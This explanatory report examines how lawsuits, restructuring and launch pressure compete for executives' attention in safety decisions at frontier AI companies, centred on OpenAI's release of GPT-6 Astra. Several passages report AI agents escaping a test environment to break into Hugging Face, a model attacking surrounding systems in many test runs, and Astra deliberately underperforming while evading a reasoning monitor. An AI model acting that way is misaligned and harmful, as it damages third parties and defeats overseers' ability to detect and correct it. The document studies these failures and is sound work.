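# Management Attention and Safety Decisions at Frontier AI Companies

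## Who makes safety decisions in an AI company, and what competes for their time

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of these companies puts a new model to use, someone has to weigh the evidence about the model's dangers and decide whether to train it further, release it or stop. This process, called safety deliberation, ends with a few executives and directors, who also raise money, answer lawsuits and oversee product launches. Their management attention, the time and thought they can give to the questions before them, is limited.

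Some of management's attention goes to governance friction, which is the time and effort spent on disputes over control, changes of legal form, lawsuits, reorganizations and approval procedures. This friction might make safety decisions worse, delay the building of more capable models, do both, or do neither. Nobody has measured its effect inside an AI company, so the evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires knowing who decides what.

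### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety framework sets the rules for deciding on such a release. A safety framework is a company's published rules for how it tests models for severe risks and what it must do in response to the results.

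OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The harms in question are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

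Staff first run automated tests on the model, then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. Astra's tests ran in early August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after a separate incident in July, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further testing had confirmed the Critical rating, and the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

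OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership but has no veto. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing. It then reads a second report, on safeguards, and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms.

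The test results for OpenAI's Astra show how much evidence decision-makers can have to weigh. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra was also better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models to answer questions badly on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. Like the company's leaders, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, was short of time, and it did not finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when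 it acts as an agent.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final safety decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision.

The committee has become stronger on paper since April 2025, when OpenAI last revised the framework. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the conditions let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has testified that it formally requested a delay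 twice, that its questions held up other models too, and that it met no pushback. The campaign notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used this power.

In its posts about Astra on August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3, OpenAI used "we" throughout and named neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board committee. An outsider can work out who had the power to stop Astra, but not whether anyone considered doing so.

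### The people and bodies who decide

The OpenAI committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI set it up in 2024 and left later that year. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended, and later became an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he has a seat on the Foundation's board and on the committee, but is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and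 from all model evaluations.

A Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, it requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve a "safety case" before the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the governance section thin and too reliant on the company's own judgment.

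Anthropic follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8. The policy centers on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead, and it provides for outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version from the same year, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that Anthropic justifies partly by how little danger its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

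Meta has a Frontier AI Framework of its own. OpenAI credits it with helping to shape the criteria for which dangers OpenAI tracks.

### What else reaches the same people

In May 2026 Altman was in court because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owns a competitor, had sued over its shift to a for-profit structure. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

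The trial touched on most of the other matters Altman was handling. He testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. He also described Musk's repeated attempts to have Tesla absorb OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The trial also took up some of Kolter's time, since he testified about how the safety committee works.

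Governments also add work, some of it meant to protect safety. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's list of them includes an annual public report on the company's mission, yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, and a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. New laws in California and the European Union led OpenAI to write a second set of rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Important changes to the framework go before the Safety and Security Committee, an approval procedure that can protect safety but also add to the work of the people who run it.

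Safety and capability work compete directly for computing capacity. Capability work is the research, engineering and product work that makes models more able or brings them to users. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring of models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Someone has to approve that use of computing power. Hiring takes time too. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, and in September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

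Product launches also compete for decision-makers' time. OpenAI added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on September 22, and a line of always-on agents called dots on September 29. When it revised the Preparedness Framework in 2025, OpenAI cited faster releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests, with occasional deeper reviews. This saves more work for the testers than for the people who have to judge what the results mean. Kolter testified in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The board committee that oversees their work consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff.

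### Three competing claims

The crowding-out claim is that governance friction worsens safety deliberation by taking attention away from it. Economists have formal models of limited attention, but an example shows the basic idea. A director who spends the week on a lawsuit reads the test results late or asks fewer questions about them. The best evidence would be safety reviews that get worse when the reviewers have to deal with an unrelated dispute and recover when it ends. The dispute has to be unrelated because a dispute about safety could also affect reviews by changing what leaders believe, not just by taking up their time.

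The slowdown claim is that friction delays capability work. If this is right, training runs and launches should slip during a dispute because nobody is free to approve them or because staff are busy elsewhere. OpenAI held Astra back because of what its tests and the July attack had revealed, so that delay is not evidence for the claim. The two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested are not evidence either, unless something other than safety caused them.

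The same overload can produce either effect, depending on what happens by default when nobody decides. A distracted committee delays a release that needs its approval but lets through one that goes ahead unless someone objects. Defaults also matter for decisions made by staff at lower levels. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required, and it continued. By contrast, under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

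The priorities explanation, a rival to the crowding-out claim, is that safety gets little attention mainly because leaders value it less or face commercial pressure, not because they are distracted. When Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that he had long disagreed with the leadership about "core priorities" and that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). If he is right, safety reviews should be thin even in quiet months, and should get thinner when a competitor launches a model rather than when a lawsuit arrives. Freeing up leaders' time would help only if distraction is part of the problem. The two explanations could both be partly true, since busy people tend to drop what matters least to them.

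These are hard to tell apart from outside. Executives' calendars and board minutes are private, and most public knowledge of the committee's delays comes from testimony in a lawsuit. Several changes also often happen close together. Between July 21 and September 9, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, paused training, announced a rewrite of its safety framework, rated a model Critical for the first time, released it and appointed Christiano. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company also folded its Preparedness team into other groups. If the review of Astra was better or worse than earlier ones, any of these changes could be the reason.

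The framework is an example of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level 17 months later, before OpenAI had made the update. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was therefore improvising its safeguards. Crowding-out could explain the delay, because in those months OpenAI's leaders had dealt with the restructuring, the trial and reported plans to sell shares to the public. But the company did find time to write the Frontier Governance Framework, and breaking those rules can bring penalties under California law. This fits the priorities explanation better. Or perhaps OpenAI expected more time before a model reached the Critical level. Internal drafts and meeting records from that period might show which explanation is right.

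## What theories of limited attention predict

The best-known account of why busy organizations overlook things is a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. The more information an organization has, the less attention it can give to each piece.

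Information therefore takes up more of its readers' time than its writers'. Engineers write a report on a model's dangers once, but every director who opens it has to spend time on it. Simon concluded that a new department or computer system relieves the rest of an organization only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", that is, if it takes in more information than it passes on. By that standard, OpenAI's safety staff of about 200 would make the board committee's job easier if they settled most questions themselves and sent up a few, but harder if they forwarded everything they found.

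A safety framework can filter information in the way Simon wanted. In a 1954 study of accounting departments at seven organizations, he and his colleagues found that managers used figures both to judge how well they were doing and to see which problems to look into. *Attention and organizations*, a survey of the research by Jonaityte and Warglien, links the second use to the "principle of exception", under which managers step in only where the numbers are out of line. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds serve a similar purpose, since leaders can worry less about a model far below those levels. But no threshold will alert anyone to a danger outside the tracked categories.

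Richard Cyert and James March added office politics to the theory of limited attention in 1963. People in a company want incompatible things and cannot agree on one ranking of goals, so the company attends to the goals one after another. Jonaityte and Warglien give the example of a firm under pressure to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers. It takes care of production first and customers later, so nobody has to settle the conflict. An AI company that worked this way would turn to safety after a scare and to speed after a competitor's launch, without weighing one against the other. Outsiders might think it neglected safety after the launch because it was distracted, when it was avoiding a conflict among its own people.

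In 1972, March, Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen developed a more radical version, the "garbage can" model. In this model, problems, people and occasions for making decisions come together partly by chance timing, and most decisions solve no problem. Some happen by "oversight", before anyone has connected the relevant problem to the decision, and others by "flight", after the problem has moved to another meeting. Leaders would be deciding by oversight if they approved a release while a worrying test result was still waiting to go on another committee's agenda.

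### How an issue reaches the people who decide

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built this tradition into a general theory of how companies behave. It has three principles:

- **Focus of attention:** decision-makers can deal with only a few issues and possible responses at a time, and what they do depends on which ones.
- **Situated attention:** what they focus on depends on the situation they are in, more than on their personal characteristics.
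- **Structural distribution of attention:** the company's rules, resources and relationships determine who ends up in which situation, and with which issues in front of them.

Ocasio supports the second principle with field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one. They littered even less when there was a single piece of litter on the ground, or when they saw someone else drop litter in a clean place. In Ocasio's reading, the lone violation drew their attention to the rule against littering rather than making them more public-spirited.

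Meetings, reports and approval procedures direct much of the attention in companies. Committee members who meet in a factory are likely to think more about manufacturing than members who meet at headquarters. A meeting's agenda, its length and how close it is to other meetings affect which issues come up and how much effort goes into finding responses. People can also influence a meeting without attending it. Ocasio gives the example of a chief executive who shapes the attention of the board's pay committee. OpenAI's leadership may have similar influence over the Safety Advisory Group, since it appoints the members.

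Governance friction could therefore harm safety deliberation without reducing the time directors spend on it. A lawsuit might move the test results from the top of the agenda to the bottom, or put the safety meeting on the same afternoon as a call with lawyers. Records of the hours directors spent on safety would not show this harm.

A shortage of attention harms routine work less than unfamiliar work. Ocasio compares a new driver, who has to think about every gear change, with an experienced one, who changes gear without thinking. Similarly, a safety team's tenth review of a similar model may take little thought from senior managers. The first model to reach a Critical threshold has no precedent, so it needs their careful thought, which is hardest to get in a busy week.

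How far attention limits a whole company is less clear. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), a review that Ocasio co-wrote, stresses that the theory treats only an individual's attention as limited at any one moment. An organization can expand its capacity, though not infinitely, by spreading issues over more people and channels. The review leaves open whether there is a threshold beyond which pursuing more goals makes a company less effective, and whether generative AI will make it easier or harder to stay focused. By Simon's test, an AI monitoring system saves attention if it resolves most of its own alerts, but uses it up if it sends them all to a human.

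The theory is also hard to test. Joseph and colleagues still want better measures of attention and better ways to identify its effects. Researchers often infer what executives attend to from earnings calls and annual reports, which show what executives choose to talk about in public.

### When overload outlasts its cause

Safety reviews may not recover once a dispute is over. Nelson Repenning, a management researcher at MIT, and his coauthors built two simulation models in which a temporary overload can do permanent damage.

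*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) draws on more than five years of research at large American manufacturers to explain firefighting, the unplanned use of engineers and other resources to fix problems found late in a product's development. Some managers were proud of firefighting, including one who said, "We are a good fourth-quarter team."

In the model, a company launches one product a year, and each product takes two years. The first year is for early work, such as finding out what customers need and whether the technology is feasible, and the second is for design and testing. The same engineers do both, so every year they divide their time between this year's product and next year's. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, makes the chance of an error in a design task depend on how much early work the company did the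 year before. In simplified notation:

chance of an error = a + b × (1 − f)

Here f is the share of the early work the company completes, a is the error rate if it completes all of that work, and b is the increase in the error rate if it completes none.

When engineers are scarce, the product nearest launch gets them. One project manager explained why: "Around here the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". Next year's product then gets less early work, so it reaches the design stage with more errors and needs even more engineers to fix them. This leaves still less time for the product after that.

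The cycle can also run in the other direction, depending on where the company starts. In the simulation by Repenning and colleagues, a company that completes 60% of its early work one year completes about 75% the next year and almost all of it the year after. A company that completes 40% manages only about 25% the next year and eventually does none. The tipping point is somewhere between the two. A company that normally does all its early work recovers from a one-year workload increase of 20%, but never from one of 25%. The closer a company's normal workload is to its capacity, the smaller the increase needed to push it past the tipping point.

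Managers rarely notice the damage firefighting causes, because it rescues this year's product quickly and visibly, and the damage shows up a year or more later in a different product. By then they see engineers skipping the early work and blame the engineers.

Much safety work resembles the early work in this model. Staff have to build tests before an AI model needs them, decide in advance which results would stop a release, and keep the safety framework up to date. This month's launches don't depend on that work, but skipping it makes the next review harder. OpenAI's overdue rewrite of its framework is an example. If the comparison holds, friction could harm both safety and capability work, since a company that is always firefighting also builds worse products.

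The comparison is loose, though, because the model covers engineers' hours rather than executives' attention, and it assumes fixed launch dates. An AI company can hold back a release, as OpenAI did with Astra, but Repenning argues that competition can fix the date in practice, as it does for chipmakers whose customers are about to release new phones. Holding back a release also does not necessarily free anyone's time. In the model, postponing a troubled project does not end the firefighting, because the project keeps using engineers until it launches.

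Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, modeled overload that builds up within minutes. They started from Karl Weick's analysis of the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A series of ordinary interruptions had worn down one of the crews before its captain began to take off without clearance. In the model, interruptions arrive, pile up, and leave the pile when someone deals with them correctly. Stress is the pace needed to clear the pile in time, divided by people's normal pace. If a crew normally handles 10 interruptions a minute and has 20 to clear within a minute, its stress level is 2. Moderate stress makes people faster, but too much makes them slower and more prone to mistakes, and then the pile grows even if interruptions arrive at the usual rate.

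A slightly larger surge in interruptions can make an organization collapse instead of recover. Rudolph and Repenning's simulated organization recovered when they increased the flow of interruptions by 100% for one minute, but collapsed when they increased it by 120% for one minute, even though the flow then returned to normal. Uneven arrivals can also cause collapse. In two runs with the same average flow, the organization survived the steadier one but collapsed after about an hour in the run with twice as much variation. Extra staff raise the tipping point but don't remove it, and they add work because people have to coordinate.

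Before the collapse, people respond to a growing backlog by working faster. This works for a while, and they become more confident that they can take on more. An executive who sincerely reports that the company coped with a very busy month may therefore be describing a company close to its limit.

This model probably applies to staff who are responding to a cyberattack, but not to a board in the middle of a lawsuit. Rudolph and Repenning limit it to urgent interruptions that people must resolve within minutes or a few hours. The model relies on the Yerkes-Dodson law, the claim that performance rises and then falls as stress increases. The law comes from experiments in which researchers gave mice electric shocks, and psychologists dispute how widely it applies. Studies of stress over weeks or months often do not find this pattern.

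### A queue of decisions

Delays can grow quickly even if nobody gets stressed or makes more mistakes. The following example illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a company's leaders can settle an average of 10 issues a week, and an average of 7 arrive. They take the issues one at a time, in order of arrival. The gaps between arrivals and the time each issue takes vary at random (in the standard model, both follow exponential distributions). The mean time from an issue's arrival to a decision is then 1 divided by the spare capacity, which is 1/(10 − 7) of a week, or about 2.3 days.

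If a dispute takes up a fifth of the leaders' time, they can settle only 8 issues a week, and the mean time to a decision rises to 1/(8 − 7), or one week. The mean triples because the dispute uses up two thirds of the leaders' slack. The chance that they settle an issue within a week falls from 1 − e^−3, or 95%, to 1 − e^−1, or 63%.

| Leaders' time lost to the dispute | Issues they can settle per week | Mean time to a decision | Chance of a decision within a week |
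|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.3 days | 95% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.5 days | 86% |
| 20% | 8 | 7 days | 63% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 14 days | 39% |
| 30% | 7 | Keeps growing | Keeps falling |

In every row except the last, leaders still settle seven issues a week on average, so counting decisions alone would show no effect of the dispute. The delay matters most for projects that need several approvals in a row. If a project needs six, and each takes a week instead of a third of a week, it finishes four weeks later.

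These are long-run averages, and the queue takes time to build up. Waits approach a week if a dispute takes a fifth of leaders' time for months, but they stay well below that if it ends within a few days. The queue shrinks again once the dispute is over, and nothing in this example has a tipping point.

Leaders could also keep the queue from growing. To settle issues at the old pace with four fifths of their time, they would have to spend 20% less time on each one, so each decision would get less thought. The resulting harm is harder to calculate than the harm from a longer queue, and much harder for outsiders to see.

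### The default rule decides who pays for the delay

The example also shows that the effect of congestion can depend heavily on the default rule, meaning what happens when nobody decides. Suppose a researcher objects to a launch that is a week away. If the launch goes ahead unless leaders stop it, congestion weakens safety, because the dispute in the example raises from 5% to 37% the chance that the model is released before they have dealt with the objection. If the launch instead needs their approval, and the request reaches them a week beforehand, congestion slows capability work, because the dispute raises the chance of a delayed launch from 5% to 37%.

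Climbing teams on Everest often use a default rule of this kind. They agree to turn around at a set hour, wherever they are, because lack of oxygen makes them bad at judging whether to go on. The rule works because they choose it at base camp, while they can still think clearly. Rudolph and Repenning cite a disaster in which climbers broke such rules and nine people died.

One company can have both kinds of default. At OpenAI, a model rated High has to wait until leadership accepts its safeguards, so if those leaders are overloaded, the release would probably be late. The board can reverse a decision leadership has already made, so an overloaded board would let the release go ahead. A single lawsuit that took up everyone's time could therefore delay one launch and let another proceed without proper oversight.

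Requiring approval does not always protect safety. Safety staff also need approvals, such as for hiring people or getting computing power for monitoring, and safety suffers when those approvals are delayed. Leaders under pressure can also bypass an approval rule. For example, if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is slow, leadership may go ahead without it.

Leaders also sometimes take issues out of order. Suppose two of the seven weekly issues in the example are about safety and five are about products, and the dispute still takes a fifth of the leaders' time. If they drop everything else whenever a safety issue comes in, they settle it in 1.2 days on average, while product issues take more than nine days. If they put products first, product issues take 2.3 days, the same as the average issue before the dispute, and safety issues take almost 19 days. The leaders are equally busy in both cases,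 but in the second the product teams might barely notice the dispute, and an outsider who looked at launch dates would conclude that it had done no harm.

Delegation can shorten the wait for everyone. If deputies take over three of the seven issues, leaders have four to settle and time for eight. The mean time to a decision then falls to under two days, which is shorter than before the dispute. The gain shrinks if the deputies keep coming back with questions. If two of the three issues return to the leaders and take as much of their time as they would have without delegation, the mean is three and a half days.

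Deputies also need the authority to stop things. Otherwise they can only pass a warning up to someone who has it, and the default rule applies while they wait. Even with that authority, they may follow the default, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they saw no need to stop the cybersecurity test.

### Whether attention is the real cause

Delegation complicates the crowding-out claim. A frontier AI company can afford to hire more deputies and give its board committee a staff. If the committee goes years without a staff, its members may well be short of time, but that shortage results from the company's choice.

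A dispute that takes a small part of leaders' time for a few days creates only a short queue, and one that lasts a year gives the company time to hire and delegate. The claim is therefore most plausible for disputes that last weeks or a few months, and for short crises that take up all of leaders' time just when a release decision is due. It is also more plausible for decisions that leaders cannot easily hand over. If Altman handed a release decision to someone else during a crisis, that person would still have to learn the evidence.

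A deeper problem is that people can call a choice "lack of attention" afterward. An executive who cared little about a warning and one who never got around to it leave the same record, and the second explanation is kinder. Ocasio's theory does not separate the two, because it includes values and incentives among the things that direct attention. In his account, a company's rules and rewards rank its issues, and decision-makers attend to those that rank highest. That is probably true, but it means the theory can describe any neglect of safety as a pattern of attention, including neglect that the priorities explanation would attribute to commercial pressure.

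The effects of incentives and limited attention overlap in economic research too. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out that paying people more for one task draws their attention away from their other tasks. Workers also tend to put in more effort just before an evaluation and less afterward. According to Jonaityte and Warglien, this could be due to rational calculation or limited attention, and researchers have not yet separated the two explanations. Firefighting has a similar mix of causes. It starts because there are too few engineers, but managers neglect early work because they are punished for late launches and rarely for skipping that work.

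The crowding-out claim makes a distinct prediction only if workload affects safety decisions while priorities stay the same. One way to check is to compare safety reviews with other work that is important but not urgent. If leaders are simply short of time, office leases, pension plans and minor product decisions should be late too. If only the safety reviews are late, the more likely cause is that leaders care little about safety.

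The two models differ on what happens after a dispute ends. In the queue example, decisions speed up again once leaders have their time back. In the firefighting model, a company past its tipping point keeps neglecting early work long after its workload returns to normal. So if safety reviews stay thin after a lawsuit ends, the lawsuit may have done lasting damage, or the reviews may have been thin all along because leaders did not value them. An outsider could tell which by reading reviews from before the lawsuit, if the company kept them and allowed access.

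## Statistical studies of distracted executives and directors

Deaths and illnesses can take up leaders' time without changing what they care about. A director whose colleague dies has to take over some of the colleague's work, but has no new reason to value safety or profit differently. Economists have run several natural experiments on executives and directors, using such outside events in place of random assignment. Most found that companies do worse, usually in profits or share prices, when people at the top are busy elsewhere. The studies that measure safety mostly have weaker designs.

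### How leaders divide their time

In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues followed the heads of 1,114 manufacturing companies in six countries for a week each. Researchers phoned each CEO or an assistant in the morning to ask about the day's plans, and again in the evening to ask what had happened. The average CEO worked 50 hours and spent 70% of that time dealing with other people. Most of the rest went to travel and preparation.

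Emergencies took up 4% of CEOs' work time, or about two hours a week, and CEOs canceled just under 10% of what they had planned. So in an ordinary week, CEOs mostly attend to what they scheduled. A day in court takes about four times as long as the emergencies in a normal week.

The diaries probably miss the worst weeks. Only 17% of the companies approached took part, and 16 CEOs who had agreed dropped out partway because personal or business problems made them hard to reach. The diaries record whom CEOs met, such as finance staff or suppliers, but not whether they discussed safety. Bandiera and colleagues found that CEOs who held larger meetings with other executives ran more productive companies than those who mostly met production staff and suppliers one at a time. A difference of one standard deviation in this behavior was associated with 7% more sales from the same labor and capital.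 This is a correlation, and the researchers think some companies are better off with the second kind of CEO.

Lo, Brahm and colleagues (2021) argue in *Managing with Style?* that managers who are short of time focus on what they know best. In their model, a manager has two equally important tasks and acts only on information that is precise enough to be useful. If she has little attention to spare, she can learn something useful only about the task she already understands, so she concentrates on that. When she has enough attention to learn about both, she puts more time into the one she knows less well.

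Lo and colleagues tested the model on 126 department managers at a Japanese retailer and on sales managers at Chile's largest drinks maker. Both groups behaved as the model predicted. In 32 months of Chilean sales records, managers with more experience in beer sold relatively more beer than soft drinks, but only in the hot months, when demand surges. The evidence is limited because the survey answers are the managers' own estimates, sales measure attention only indirectly, and none of these people ran a company.

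If executives behave the same way, the effect of a dispute depends on who is in charge. A chief executive who knows fundraising better than hacking tests might neglect the test results in a busy month, even while caring about safety as much as ever. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher on OpenAI's committee, might read the test results first and neglect other matters. The priorities explanation does not imply that expertise would matter in this way.

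### When the chief executive is away

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company's results under the same CEO in years when the CEO had a hospital stay and years when the CEO did not. A ten-day stay cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also fell.

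Illness is not perfectly random, because stress at a failing company can make a CEO ill, and a CEO may put off treatment until business is slow. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and then using only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The results held both times. A CEO might also hurry back to a company that is doing well, which would make long stays look more harmful than they are. To account for this, they estimated the length of each stay from how often the same diagnosis leads to a long stay across Denmark.

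Companies invested less while their chief executive was in hospital, which supports the slowdown claim. Bennedsen and colleagues saw no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around the stays, so the companies did not make up for the absence by hiring. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect on profitability was about half as large as for chief executives.

But absence is more extreme than distraction. Danish employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no stay. A chief executive on trial can still answer messages in the evening. The companies were also small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. They probably had fewer deputies to step in than OpenAI or Google has.

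Bereavement is a closer match, because a grieving CEO may well be at work but thinking about something else. In an early draft, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that Danish companies' performance declined after deaths in the CEO's immediate family. They found no such decline when a board member died, which suggests that these companies' directors mattered less to daily business.

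### Directors with too much to do

Directors are harder to study because the busiest ones are often the most sought after. A director with four board seats may have little time for each, but she may hold them because she is good at the job. Early studies of busy boards contradicted one another. *Going Overboard?* traces the disagreement to differences in samples and methods, and finds that busy boards are, on balance, associated with worse performance.

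*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) avoids the problem by studying what happens to one company when a director dies at another. Suppose Ann and Bob sit on the same committee at company A, and Ann is also a director of company B. When Bob dies, Ann takes on some of his work at A and has less time for B. Company B has not lost a director, and Ann's ability has not changed. The comparison companies have directors who sat on a board with the person who died but not on the same committee, so they did not take on the extra work.

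Falato and colleagues found 633 director deaths between 1988 and 2007, with links to 2,551 other companies. After a sudden death, share prices fell by 1.55% at companies with a director who had served on a committee with the deceased at another company. In the comparison group, they rose by 0.19%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, and when the surviving director was already busy.

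The gap of 1.74 percentage points is surprisingly large. For a company worth $10 billion, it comes to $174 million, which is a lot for part of one director's time. To react this way, investors would also have had to notice which committee the dead director had served on at a different company. The result is more believable because the quality of the affected companies' reported earnings later got worse and their CEOs extracted more pay, as one would expect if directors were checking less.

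In *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, Masulis and Zhang (2018) counted many more kinds of distraction. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares, from 2000 to 2013. Each of their 93,665 observations covers one independent director at one company in one year. They classed a director as distracted if the director had a serious illness, won a major award, or had an important role at another company that was going through an event such as a merger, a change of CEO or a misconduct investigation. In most cases the distraction had to last at least half the year to count. By this measure, 21.9% of directors were distracted in a typical year.

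Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of their board meetings, an increase equal to half the 2.4% rate among all directors. Masulis and Zhang also found that when the share of distracted directors rose by one standard deviation, return on assets fell by 2.9% of its median level, so a median return of 10% would fall to about 9.7%. The logarithm of Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, fell by 3.76%.

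The harm depended on which directors were distracted. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions went badly mainly when they were those with acquisition experience. A generally bad year for the company would not produce this pattern. Distraction among outside directors with ties to the company made no significant difference, perhaps because they had never done much to check management.

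The most common distraction in the data was a falling share price at the director's other company. Someone who sits on the boards of two struggling companies may be a poor director rather than a distracted one. Masulis and Zhang got consistent results when they counted only personal events and events unrelated to poor performance, which makes this explanation less likely.

A harder problem for the crowding-out claim is that these studies measured the damage at the directors' other companies, not at the company in trouble. Companies in the middle of a merger or an investigation held more board meetings than usual. A lawsuit against OpenAI might therefore lead its directors to give more attention to OpenAI and less to their other boards. The extra meetings could leave less time for safety, or directors could use them to raise safety questions.

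*Busy Directors* also uses outside events that make a director busier on another board, and it finds that directors usually monitor less when their colleagues do. This pattern does not hold in a crisis, when the rest of the board may make up for a distracted colleague. *Busy Directors* also finds that shareholders can gain from a director's extra work on another board when the director learns something there that is useful to their company. For example, a director who has just dealt with a cyberattack at a bank might ask better questions about a model like GPT-6 Astra.

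### What managers do when nobody is watching

Shareholders watch companies too, and they can look away. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2014), in *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, studied 21,872 US companies and 6,207 institutional investors, such as mutual funds, from 1980 to 2010. They could not observe distraction directly, so they inferred it from what else the investors owned. If a fund owns many bank shares and those shares crash, its managers presumably watch the banks and spend less time on the toymaker they also own. In simplified notation:

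distraction = sum over investors of (investor's weight in the company × share of its portfolio in other industries with extreme returns)

An industry has extreme returns if its returns are the highest or lowest of 12 industries that quarter. Suppose a company has two investors. One has a weight of 0.6 and half its portfolio in such industries, while the other has a weight of 0.4 and nothing in them. The company's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3.

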